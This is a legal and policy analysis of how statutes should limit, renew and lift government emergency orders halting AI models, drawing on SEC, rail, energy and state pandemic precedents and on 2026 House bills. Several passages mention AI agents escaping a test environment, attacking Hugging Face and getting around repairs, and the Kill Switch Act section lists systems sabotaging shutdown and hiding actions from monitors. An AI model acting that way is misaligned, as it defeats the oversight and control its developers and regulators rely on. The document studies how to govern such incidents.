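The FRA did not bind itself to lift the order, even if SEPTA did everything on the list. SEPTA could obtain relief only with the FRA's approval, and Section 20104 lets the department keep an order in force "for as long as the emergency situation exists." A drafter who wants binding rescission conditions has to write that the agency "shall" lift the order once the developer meets them, and set a deadline for the agency to check whether it has.

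A good argument against that is that an agency may bind itself to the wrong conditions if it writes them too early. If a regulator had halted OpenAI's agents on July 5, it might have listed only the repairs that OpenAI thought sufficient, and an agent got around those within days. The FAA avoided this problem with the 737 MAX by keeping the planes grounded until it had approved a complete repair, but Boeing had no date to plan around.

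Conditions are therefore most useful once investigators know the cause, which in the six-month case is on day 45. On the first day, the agency could fairly require the developer to preserve its records, give investigators access and cut the model off from the internet, but it could not yet specify the repair.

### Staging, and the gap between the stages

The main argument for two orders is that the agency has less evidence at first than it will have later. It would first issue a short provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts. It would issue a final order, which can last longer, only if a fuller investigation supported it. The provisional order can rest on limited evidence because a mistake would delay the developer by only weeks. A mistaken final order could delay it by most of a year, so the agency should have to prove more, after the developer has had a chance to respond.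 Congress arranged the SEC's powers this way in Sections 12(k) and 12(j).

Staging the halt would take staff away from reading transcripts to prepare a case for the final order. An agency that has publicly called a model dangerous may also be reluctant to find otherwise two months later. But without staging, the agency could impose the full-length halt on an untested suspicion.

The agency also has to start the second stage. Judges have long dealt with this problem in temporary restraining orders. In *Pan Am. World Airways, Inc. v. Flight Engineers' Intern. Ass'n* (1962), the Second Circuit held that a judge should grant or refuse a preliminary injunction after a hearing, and may not use the hearing as a reason to prolong the temporary order. Rule 65(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* requires the court to schedule that hearing "at the earliest possible time" and to dissolve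 the order if the party that obtained it does not then press for an injunction.

Pesticide law has an equivalent for an agency. Under the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency can suspend a pesticide's registration to prevent an imminent hazard, but generally only if it has already issued a "notice of intention to cancel" or issues one at the same time. The manufacturer therefore knows from the start that a second stage is coming and what the agency proposes. Opening proceedings early does not ensure that they end quickly. The DEA must also open its proceedings on the day of the suspension, and its cases still took well over a year on average.

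If the provisional order expires before the final order takes effect, the developer can restart in between. Suppose a provisional AI halt lasts 60 days in the six-month case. The investigators report on day 45, and the agency needs 30 days to hear the developer and write its reasons, so it issues the final order on day 75. The developer can lawfully run the model from day 60 to day 75, although the agency already has the investigators' report. If the final order took effect 30 days after service, as bank orders normally do, the gap would last until day 105. A similar gap in a stock suspension lets people trade a doubtful share for a few weeks. In an AI halt, it could leave enough time for an attack, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in no more than three days.

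The banking approach closes the gap by keeping the first order in force until the second takes effect. But it also removes the deadline, which puts the developer back in the position of a suspended pharmacy. Longer provisional orders would only partly solve the problem. A 90-day order would cover the first stage of this example with 15 days to spare, but it would expire too soon if the investigators were a month late.

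In North Dakota courts, a judge may extend a restraining order until the earliest time the court can hear the motion for a preliminary injunction. After that hearing, the judge may extend it again by up to 14 days if that much time is needed to decide, and must record the reasons. This gives the judge time to write a decision without rewarding a late start. The judge can exceed the 14 days for good cause. A drafter adapting the rule for an AI agency should leave that exception out, since the agency would be deciding whether its own reason for delay was good enough.

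For the six-month case, a limited bridge would extend the provisional order only if the agency had opened the second stage on time and had already heard the developer. If the order lasted 60 days and the hearing took place on day 58, a 14-day bridge would give the agency until day 74 to decide, one day less than the example requires.

The agency is also best placed to set rescission conditions when it issues a final order. By then the investigators have explained the fault, so the agency can specify the repair and the test. It only has to find that the danger is real and state what would remove it, so it can issue the order before the testers establish, on day 150, whether the repair works. The final order still needs its own time limit, in case the conditions are impossible to meet or the agency never finds time to check them.

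The table compares the four endings, and then three ways of joining a provisional order to a final one.

| What ends the order | Speed | Risk of lapse during danger | Risk of an endless order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, as in Rule 65(b) | Fast: 14 days, or 28 with one extension | High if the work outlasts the date | Low if the statute voids overdue orders |
| End of a proceeding, as for drug registrations | Slow: yearly averages of 647 days in 2008 and 459 in 2012 | Low | High without a deadline for the proceeding |
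| Lapse without a decision, as for hazardous materials | Fast on paper: 30 days from a petition | Low if an official signs the finding on time | High after that finding, or if nobody petitions |
| Rescission conditions, as in an improved railroad order | Depends on the repair and the agency's check | Low if the conditions address the true cause | Moderate; higher if the agency can keep adding conditions |
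| Two stages, with no bridge | Fast for the first order | High if the final order is late | Low for the first order |
| Two stages, first order continuing until the second takes effect, as for banks | Slow unless the second stage has a deadline | Low | High without that deadline |
| Two stages, with a short bridge after the hearing | Fairly fast | Moderate; a very late decision still leaves a gap | Low if the bridge has no exceptions and the final order has a cap |

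## Writing the renewal clause

When an emergency order is about to expire and the danger remains, the agency will want to issue another. A statute's renewal clause determines whether the agency may do so, how often, and what it must show each time. Legislatures have handled renewal in five main ways, and each has been tested in practice at least once.

### Leaving the clause out

Section 12(k)(1)(A) has no renewal clause. For more than thirty years, the SEC treated that silence as permission to renew its halt orders. The Supreme Court then held in *Sloan* that one set of events supports only one capped period, but by then the shareholders had been free to trade again for two years.

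Leaving the renewal clause out and relying on *Sloan* for a strict limit is risky, because a court could decide that the new statute differs from the securities laws. It also leaves the agency with no lawful way to continue a halt that it needs. If the agency issued a second order anyway, the developer would have to obey it or risk penalties while the courts decided.

### Asking the legislature

Michigan's Emergency Management Act of 1976 lets the governor declare an emergency for 28 days. The governor must then end it unless both houses of the legislature approve an extension for a specific number of days. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency over COVID-19 on March 10, 2020. Legislators extended it to April 30 but refused to go further. On April 30 Whitmer ended the emergency, as the Act required, and declared a new one over the same pandemic. Her lawyers argued that the Act obliged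 her to declare an emergency whenever one existed.

The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *In re Certified Questions* (2020). If a governor could end an emergency and immediately declare it again, neither the 28-day limit nor the legislature's refusal would have any effect. The Act did not expressly forbid a second declaration, but the court inferred the ban from the requirement of a vote, much as the Justices in *Sloan* had inferred one from the ten-day cap.

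Whitmer had also relied on an older law, the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, which had no time limit and required no vote. The court struck that law down by four votes to three. The majority held that it gave the governor too much legislative power, partly because the emergency powers could last indefinitely. Within days, the state health department reimposed many of the restrictions under a separate public health statute.

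A renewal clause does little if officials can impose the same restriction under another law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with export controls, which Congress did not write for that purpose. If an AI statute capped halts at 90 days but did not mention export controls, the department might use them to keep a halt in place on day 91.

In Wisconsin, a state of emergency expires after 60 days unless the legislature extends it by joint resolution. Governor Tony Evers declared an emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and it expired on May 11 without an extension. He declared another on July 30, then others in September, November and January 2021. On February 4, the legislature revoked the January declaration, and Evers issued a new one the same day.

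In *Fabick v. Evers* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Governor Evers. Justice Brian Hagedorn reasoned that each emergency depends on an "enabling condition," and that a governor gets 60 days for each condition unless the legislature grants more. He accepted that it might not always be easy to tell when facts amount to a new condition. But COVID-19 had been a constant threat, and nobody could suggest it had gone away and come back.

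That reasoning matters for gaps between orders, an issue *Sloan* left in some doubt. Wisconsin had no declared emergency for the 80 days before July 30, but the majority still treated the later declarations as successive ones over the same condition. A federal court would not have to follow a state court's reading of a different statute, though the same logic would apply to an agency that waited a week before repeating its order.

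Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the three dissenters, thought that the same virus could cause more than one emergency. Conditions had changed between the declarations. For example, cases surged in the summer, and the virus spread quickly among students when universities reopened in September. In her view, a governor could respond to each of these developments with a new declaration.

Her argument makes sense as public health policy, since a surge can threaten hospitals that were coping a month earlier, but it works less well as a reading of a time limit. A pandemic produces some new development in almost any 60-day period, so a governor could nearly always justify another declaration without a vote by the legislature. The majority's reading still left Wisconsin with a remedy for a worsening pandemic, because the legislature could extend the emergency, although whether it would do so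 was a political question.

Legislative approval suits a statewide emergency better than it suits an order against one company. Governors' orders affected millions of voters, who could judge their representatives' decisions. An AI halt directly affects one developer. Legislators would have to vote on evidence that may be secret, and the developer and its rivals would lobby them.

The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights by a resolution of its own, so extending a federal halt would require a law, with either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Constitution also forbids Congress from punishing a named person by statute, and a developer might use that ban to challenge a law that prolonged a halt on its model alone. In the six-month case, Congress would have to pass the law by day 90.

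### Forbidding a repeat

Kentucky's legislature wrote the ban explicitly into law. In February 2021, it overrode Governor Andy Beshear's veto and rewrote several emergency statutes, limiting many of his pandemic restrictions to 30 days unless legislators extended them. Under the amended KRS 39A.090, once an emergency order expires, the governor may not declare a new emergency on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" without the legislature's prior approval.

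Beshear sued, and a trial judge blocked the new limits. In *Cameron v. Beshear* (August 2021), the Kentucky Supreme Court ordered the judge to dissolve that injunction. Beshear then called a special session in September, as the law was meant to make him do. The legislature extended the state of emergency to January 15, 2022, but ended his administration's statewide mask requirement in schools. The dispute was about whether the legislature could limit the governor at all, so the court did not have to decide when facts are "substantially similar."

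The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Representative Steve Cohen as H.R. 3908, uses much the same words. A President's declaration of a national emergency would expire after 20 working days of each chamber unless Congress approved it by law. Without that approval, the President could not declare another emergency over "substantially the same circumstances" for the rest of that presidential term. An approved emergency would need a new order and a new vote every year, and could last no more than five years. After that, no President could declare an emergency on substantially the same circumstances.

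The bill does not define those words. The five-year ban also has no exception for a danger that disappears and returns, such as a disease that breaks out again a decade later. A President could argue that the new outbreak was a different set of circumstances, as Hagedorn's reasoning would allow, but a drafter who intends that result should say so in the statute.

Two other parts of the bill are useful for drafting an AI statute. The bill would require the President to report the estimated length of each emergency or explain that no reasonable estimate is possible. The SEC never had to do either for Canadian Javelin. The bill would also require a status report at least every three months.

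The bill also has a large exception. Current law would still govern emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most economic sanctions, unless the President also used other kinds of emergency powers. Several of the bill's provisions refer to the enactment of a "Congressional Power of the Purse Act," which is not the bill's name. The drafters seem to have copied the text from an earlier proposal. A court might correct the mistake, but anyone who borrows a renewal clause should check what its cross-references mean in the new statute.

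A ban on repeat orders gives a halted developer a clear answer, but it works well only if the agency has another kind of order to turn to. Without one, on day 90 of the six-month case, the danger is still the one that justified the first order, so the ban blocks a second order and the developer can restart an unrepaired model.

### Extending on a finding, up to a limit

Harvey Pitt, the SEC lawyer who defended serial orders in *Sloan*, was the agency's chairman on September 11, 2001. The attacks closed the stock markets until September 17. To help them reopen, the SEC used its emergency power under Section 12(k)(2) for the first time. Among other things, it let companies buy back their own shares more easily.

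Such orders could last only ten business days, including extensions. The SEC extended the relief past that limit under Section 36 of the Exchange Act, a general power to exempt people from the securities laws. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001), a report on a bill to lengthen the limit, found that the SEC had acted "entirely within its statutory authority." That may be right for relief, but a power to exempt people from rules would not have helped the SEC prolong a ban.

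Pitt asked Congress for a longer emergency power, as Justice Rehnquist had told the SEC to do 23 years earlier. The House bill, H.R. 3060, would have allowed emergency orders of up to 30 business days. The SEC could have extended an order to a total of 90 calendar days if it found that the emergency still existed and that continuing the order was necessary. The House Committee on Financial Services regarded about three months as "a reasonable limit on Commission discretion" that still left room for immediate relief, but it gave no evidence for the figure.

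In December 2004, Congress adopted the structure but shortened the time limits. Under the current statute, an emergency order can last ten business days. The SEC can extend it only if it finds, at the time of the extension, that the emergency "still exists" and that continuing the order is necessary for one of the purposes listed in the statute. Including extensions, the order may "in no event" last more than 30 calendar days. A fresh finding is a new written determination that the ground for an order still exists, and an outer limit is a total that no number of renewals may exceed.

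The 2008 financial crisis tested both. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls, and officials feared they were driving down the share prices of weakened banks. On July 15 the SEC issued an order restricting short sales in the stocks of 19 financial companies. The order took effect on July 21, and the SEC extended it once, on July 29. It expired on August 12.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Three days later the SEC banned short selling in the stocks of 799 financial companies until October 2. It then extended the ban until three business days after the President signed the bank rescue bill, but no later than October 17, the last of the 30 days. President George W. Bush signed the bill on October 3, and the ban ended on October 8, after 21 days.

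The extension tied the end of the ban to Congress passing the rescue, but the ban would have ended on October 17 even if Congress had not passed it. The SEC wanted to keep other emergency measures, including a requirement that sellers deliver shares on time, so it wrote temporary rules to replace those orders as they expired. The outer limit pushed the agency to use a slower and more open procedure, as the *Sloan* majority had wanted a cap to do.

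It also limited the harm from what may have been a mistake. At the end of that year, SEC Chairman Christopher Cox said that the costs of the short-selling ban appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the agency would probably not do it again. Without an outer limit, the ban could not have ended until the SEC reached that conclusion.

Section 12(k)(2) still has a gap, because it limits how long "an order" may last but does not mention a second order over the same emergency. The SEC could argue on day 31 that a new order starts a new 30 days, which is close to the argument it lost in *Sloan*. Its September orders do not settle the matter, because Lehman's collapse was a new and drastic event, even though the worry about short sellers was the same as in July. Counting every order over the same events toward the outer limit would close this gap too.

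Thirty days is far too short for most AI halts, but the same structure can work with longer limits. In the six-month case, the agency would extend the order on day 90 by finding that the fault is real and the fix is unfinished. The developer and its customers would know the latest date on which the halt could end.

### Renewing without a limit

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run during an emergency. It allows renewals and sets no outer limit on them. According to the law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), an order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the department may renew it. An AI halt would compel a business to stop rather than operate, but its drafter must also decide whether to limit renewals.

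The department once used the power sparingly. It used it for 20 events from 2000 through June 2025, 11 of them involving the weather, according to *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*, an article in the trade magazine POWER. In May 2025 the department began using the power to keep old plants from closing. One was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, whose owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging to replace it and was about to shut it down.

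Energy Secretary Chris Wright has issued seven consecutive orders for Campbell, the first on May 23, 2025, and the rest in August and November 2025 and February, May, August and November 2026. The seventh runs to February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). By then the orders will have kept the plant open for 631 days, counting the first and last days. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Consumers Energy has put its spending at more than $300 million. Environmental groups estimate that the latest extension costs families in the Midwest more than $600,000 a day.

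Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first order. The department answered that an emergency did not have to be imminent, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It also said that the Secretary alone decides how much risk is too much, according to Rives (2026), who reported on the hearing for S&P Global.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from a lack of electricity that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular," and not by the states. The facts in the order did not meet that test. She worried that the department's reading would invite "frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant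 retirement as overstep*).

The decision was about what counts as an emergency and did not limit the number of renewals. *Sloan* was little help to the challengers on renewals, because Congress had expressly allowed the department to renew the orders. Without an outer limit, the definition of an emergency was the main restraint on how long the orders could continue, and it was not enforced until 476 days after the first order.

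The plant kept running even after the ruling. Only the May 2025 order was before the court, and it had expired more than a year earlier. *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a Notice & Comment column on the court's work, had raised this difficulty before the ruling. Wright issued the seventh order two months after the decision. The department said it disagreed with the judges and had asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court denied it in December (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

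Serial orders also make more work for anyone challenging them. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the department to reconsider the fourth order in the roughly 90-page *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay*. Three months later she filed another request of about the same length against the fifth. Jones Day noted that challenges to the later orders were on hold in June 2026 while the court considered the first. A renewal clause can prevent some of this work by carrying a pending challenge over to each renewed order, so that a ruling against the first order also applies to any later order that rests on the same ground.

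The European Union had a better experience with open-ended renewal. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulation across the EU, banned firms from selling binary options to ordinary investors from July 2, 2018. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price moves the right way and usually nothing if it does not. Under the regulation then in force, the ban would lapse after three months unless ESMA reviewed and renewed it. ESMA renewed it in October, January and April, and exempted some less risky products from October. It let the ban expire on July 1, 2019, because most national regulators had by then adopted permanent restrictions at least as strict.

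ESMA could stop because someone else was ready to take over. In Michigan, the state already had the permanent power to decide which plants stay open and had approved Campbell's closure, so the Energy Department could not expect the state to continue its policy. Two cases cannot prove that having a successor is what lets an agency stop, but they fit the argument for a final order that can follow a provisional one. The EU later relaxed the timetable. ESMA now has to review a ban every six months, and after two renewals it can renew for a year at a time, so it has to justify a long-standing restriction less often than a new one.

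The table applies each design to a 90-day halt in the six-month case. It also shows what would happen if the first fix failed its test on day 150, leaving the agency with 105 more days of work than it expected. For the outer limit, it uses an assumed total of 180 days.

| Renewal clause | Day 90, with the fix unfinished | Day 180, if the first fix has failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer can probably restart, but a second order would leave it waiting for a court | Same dispute, if the halt is still in force |
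| Legislative approval | The halt continues only if Congress passes a law | Congress may have to vote again |
| Ban on repeats | The developer can restart unless a separate final order applies | No further order on these facts |
| Finding, with an outer limit | The agency extends the halt | The halt ends with 105 days of work left |
| Finding, with no outer limit | The agency extends the halt | The agency extends it again, and can keep doing so |

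Requiring a fresh finding and setting an outer limit handles day 90 best, but it can fail on day 180 if the limit is too short. This favors a generous outer limit with frequent findings, but it doesn't justify removing the limit, because a developer whose second and third fixes also fail should face a longer order issued after a full hearing.

### When circumstances are new

Every design except open-ended renewal depends on telling a new danger from an old one. This is difficult in the usual case, where the danger has not changed but officials now understand it better.

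Judges have suggested three tests for when an emergency order may be renewed. In footnote 7 of *Sloan*, the Court considered whether a new fact was an independent ground for a suspension. The *Fabick* majority considered whether the threat had gone away and returned. The *Fabick* dissenters would have accepted a significant change in conditions. These tests give different answers for an AI halt that began when agents broke out of a test environment.

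| What the agency learns later | Independent ground | Danger ended and returned | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 agents took part, not the 50 named in the order | No | No | Probably |
| The first repair failed its test | No | No | Arguably |
| The model also leaks customers' data through an unrelated flaw | Yes | Yes, as a separate danger | Yes |
| After the halt expires, agents break out again through the same flaw | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

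The last row shows a weakness in the *Fabick* majority's test. If nobody repaired the flaw, it never went away, so a strict court could refuse a new order even after a second attack. The dissenters' test has the opposite fault. A competent investigation always changes what officials know, so the agency could restart the time limit whenever its staff reported new findings.

Footnote 7 gives the most sensible results. A drafter could use it to define new circumstances as an event or defect that the agency did not know about when it issued the earlier order, and that would justify an order even if the facts in the earlier order had never happened. The agency should have to show this, since it is asking for more time. Like the rule in *Sloan*, the definition works only if the earlier order states the facts it is based on.

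Under this definition, learning that 700 agents took part would not start a new period. That may look perverse, since the discovery makes the danger seem far worse and gives an official more reason to continue a halt.

The renewal clause should let better knowledge support an extension, but only a new event or defect should start a new period. Only extensions count toward the outer limit, so the agency can act on what it has learned without gaining unlimited time. If better knowledge could start a new period, an agency that investigated slowly would get more time than one that investigated quickly, because it would still have discoveries to make when the first order expired.

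The statute could stop the clock for any period in which the developer withheld information that the agency had lawfully demanded. This one exception seems fair because a developer could otherwise use up the agency's time by hiding records, then argue that the hidden facts were part of the original circumstances. The exception should cover only proven withholding, or an agency could blame every delay on the developer.

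### Fresh findings and old evidence

The Energy Department made a new finding each time it renewed the Campbell order, but the first two findings show how little that can mean. In May 2025, Wright found an emergency in the Midwest because of "a shortage of facilities for the generation of electric energy, and other causes," as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). In August, he gave the same reasons but replaced "electric energy" with "electricity," according to the department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026).

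The August order also reused some of the May order's evidence. The May order relied on a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. The report rated the region at "elevated risk" of shortages under certain conditions that summer, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), an essay critical of the orders. The August order cited the same forecast, though the order was to run well into November and a summer forecast is weak evidence of conditions then. The record had changed somewhat, because the department had published its own study of electricity supply in July.

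Requiring new evidence for every renewal of an AI halt would be a mistake, because a model does not change while it is switched off. Evidence about it therefore doesn't go out of date the way a summer forecast does when the summer ends. If transcripts from the first day show that a model attacked another company's computers, they are still good evidence on day 90 of what that model will do. If each renewal required new evidence, the agency would have to lift the halt even though the danger had not changed.

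Accepting old evidence without question would be just as bad. An agency could copy its first finding, change the date and sign it.

In a fresh finding, the agency should identify the evidence it relies on, explain why that evidence is still accurate, and address anything that has happened since it was gathered, especially repairs by the developer. On day 90 of the six-month case, the agency could rely on the investigators' report from day 45, because the developer has not finished its fix and nothing else has made the report out of date. On day 150 the testers deliver their results. If the model has passed, the agency could no longer extend the halt by citing the day-45 report alone, because the investigators described the model before it was repaired, and the developer wants to run the repaired version.

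The finding should also cover the agency's work. Old evidence is a good reason for a first extension, when investigators may have had little time. By the third extension, the agency should be able to explain what it did during the first two. If it cannot, it may lack staff or a case, and the developer should not have to wait while the agency finds out which.

Courts need this detail to review a renewal. Section 12(k)(5) confines judges to what the SEC knew when it issued an order. If an AI statute copied that rule and treated an extension as part of the original order, a court reviewing the extension might consider only the evidence from the first day and never see a later, successful repair. The statute should let the developer challenge each extension on the evidence available when the agency granted it.

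## Testing the 2026 AI bills against a six-month halt

In July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary halt an AI model. By the end of September, a group of senators and Anthropic each had a draft too. These proposals would lead to very different outcomes in the six-month case, where investigators report on day 45, the developer finishes its fix on day 105, testers deliver their results on day 150, and the agency decides on day 180. A workable law would let the agency keep the model off until the test results arrive, then require it to lift the halt promptly if they were good.

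### The FRONTIER Act's first 45 days

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 covers a model's development, deployment and internal use, so one order could stop both the training and the internal use in the six-month case.

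The Secretary could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone develop or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

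This threshold may be harder to meet than any of the deadlines. The agents in the six-month case did evade control, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't show that another could kill 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have to argue from the model's capabilities before investigators had finished assessing them.

Section 8 divides the halt into two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days from the date the developer receives it.

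The developer can shorten the 45-day period by asking for an expedited hearing within the first ten days. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order then expires seven days after the decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. If the developer asked on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38. If it asked on day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, and the order would then lapse at the 45-day limit.

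To continue the halt, the Secretary needs a final order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the length of both orders but omits a condition in the bill: the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order over the same conduct is in effect, and only after deciding the hearing or after the deadline for requesting one has passed. The Secretary therefore cannot let the provisional order expire and issue a final order later.

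In the six-month case this timing is very tight. The investigators report on the last possible day of the provisional order, and if the developer asked for its hearing on day 1, the Secretary would have to make the full finding a week before the report. Interim results might be enough to support that finding. But if the Secretary had not decided the hearing by day 45, the provisional order would lapse, no final order could follow, and the halt would end.

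After such a lapse, the Secretary could issue another provisional order over similar conduct only on "facts and circumstances materially different" from those behind the earlier one. This comes close to writing *Sloan* into the statute. The bill does not specify whether the facts have to be new or only newly discovered. If the order had named 50 agents and investigators reported on day 45 that 700 had taken part, the Secretary could call that a material difference and claim another 45 days. The developer would reply that it was the same attack. Footnote 7 of *Sloan* favors the developer, but the bill's wording could support either side.

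There is also a small gap between the stages. The provisional order lapses on the date the Secretary issues the final order, but the final order takes effect only when the developer receives it. If the Secretary signed it on a Friday and served it on Monday, neither order would bind the developer over the weekend. The sponsors could close the gap by ending the provisional order when the final one takes effect.

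### Renewal without an outer limit

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for "one or more successive periods" of up to 90 days each. The bill sets no outer limit. If the Secretary uses every available day, the orders run as follows:

- The provisional order ends on day 45.
- The final order ends on day 135.
- The first renewal ends on day 225, which covers the six-month case.
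- The second ends on day 315, which covers the 285 days needed if the first fix fails its test.
- The third ends on day 405, which covers a full year.

A Secretary who issues the final order early gives up the unused days of the provisional order. If the final order came on day 38, it would end on day 128, but a six-month halt would still need only one renewal.

Each renewal requires a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal," but those facts can be the same ones that supported the earlier order. The bill requires different facts for a second provisional order but not for a renewal, and a court would probably treat that contrast as deliberate. *Sloan* would not help the developer either, because the bill expressly authorizes repeated renewals.

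On day 135 of the six-month case, the investigators' report may still be accurate, but it describes the model before the repair. The developer finished the repair 30 days earlier, and the test results are due in 15 days. The order automatically covers modified versions of the model, so the developer could not avoid it by running the repaired one. The Secretary would still have to find that a repaired but untested model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could reasonably argue that the original danger remains until someone shows that the repair works. The developer would answer that uncertainty about a repair is not evidence of a risk. A judge would probably uphold a carefully reasoned finding, because the bill lets the court set aside an order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

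The developer can challenge the final order and each renewal in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing but has no deadline for ruling. The developer can't challenge a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and issued nothing further, no court could decide under the bill whether the facts had justified it.

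Without an outer limit, a Secretary could keep extending a halt, as the Energy Department did with its orders for the Campbell coal plant. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer better protection than the plant's owner had, mainly because it requires the Secretary to lift an order that is no longer justified. But if a developer's repairs kept failing, the government would never have to justify the halt in a fuller proceeding than the one it held in the first 45 days.

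### What would oblige the Secretary to lift it

Every order under Section 8, including a provisional one, must state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must also describe that action. The Secretary "shall" lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the criteria or the activity no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This duty makes Section 8 stronger than the railroad law behind SEPTA's order, which let the regulator decide whether to lift an order.

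A developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the developer in the six-month case applied as soon as the test results arrived on day 150, it should have an answer by day 164, 16 days earlier than the scenario assumes. The bill attaches no consequence to a late answer. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the order would stay in force until it expired on day 225, unless the developer persuaded a court to act sooner.

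Criteria written on the first day may specify the wrong repair. The Secretary can write better criteria into the final order, but may have to issue that order before the investigators report. The bill is unclear on whether the criteria can change after that, even at a renewal. If they can't, the Secretary might have to lift the order after a repair that investigators had since found inadequate. But a Secretary who can change the criteria could keep adding conditions, as the FRA did with SEPTA.

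The bill also doesn't require the criteria to be specific. An order might say only that the halt will end when the model is no longer dangerous. That would technically satisfy the requirement but leave the developer no better informed than Anthropic was after Secretary Lutnick's first letter.

### The only federal route

The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from avoiding its time limits by using another law. Its Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken outside Section 8 would be unenforceable if it rested on that risk "in whole or in substantial part," and the developer could sue to stop it.

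With this clause in force, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 if its reason had been an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons. An official could cite foreign access to sensitive technology, or a danger too small to meet the bill's threshold, and argue that Section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to prove the official's real motive. The clause would be harder to evade if it required every federal order restricting a model to state its grounds.

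The clause also makes a missed deadline more serious. If the Commerce Department let its provisional order lapse by accident, no other federal agency could act on the same grounds.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's missing end date

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill and is working on it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

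The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The harm threshold is much lower than in the FRONTIER Act, and most of these incidents require no harm. But the Secretary could not act on a danger that researchers had found before an incident occurred.

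The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." That could be a serious problem in the six-month case, where the agents broke out of a test environment, because the developer could argue that the whole episode took place during structured testing. The Secretary would have a good reply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing." The sponsors could avoid the argument by stating that the exclusion ends when a system escapes the test environment.

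The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill lists four actions: stopping inference (running the model to produce outputs), cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. Stopping inference would end internal use and reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce outputs before the training process can reward them. It would not clearly stop the developer from training a new model by other methods. The order "may include" the listed actions, so the Secretary could claim the power to halt training as well, but a developer would object that Congress listed only ways to stop a finished system.

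An order under this bill has no end date, and the Secretary has no duty to review it, renew it or lift it. The developer would have two ways to contest it:

1. Within 48 hours, it can petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the bill treats the silence as a refusal.
2. Within 60 days of the order, it can petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

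In the six-month case, the petition to the Secretary would be due on day 2 and the petition to the court on day 60. Both deadlines would pass before the developer finished its fix on day 105. A court case filed on time might still be open on day 150, but the judges would be reviewing the original order, and the developer's best evidence would be about a model it had changed since that order.

After that, the halt would last until the Secretary ended it. The developer could argue that a shutdown stops being proportionate once a repair has passed its tests, but the bill requires proportion to the incident, not to the model's present condition. *Sloan* would not help the developer, because the Court was enforcing a time limit set by statute, and this bill has none.

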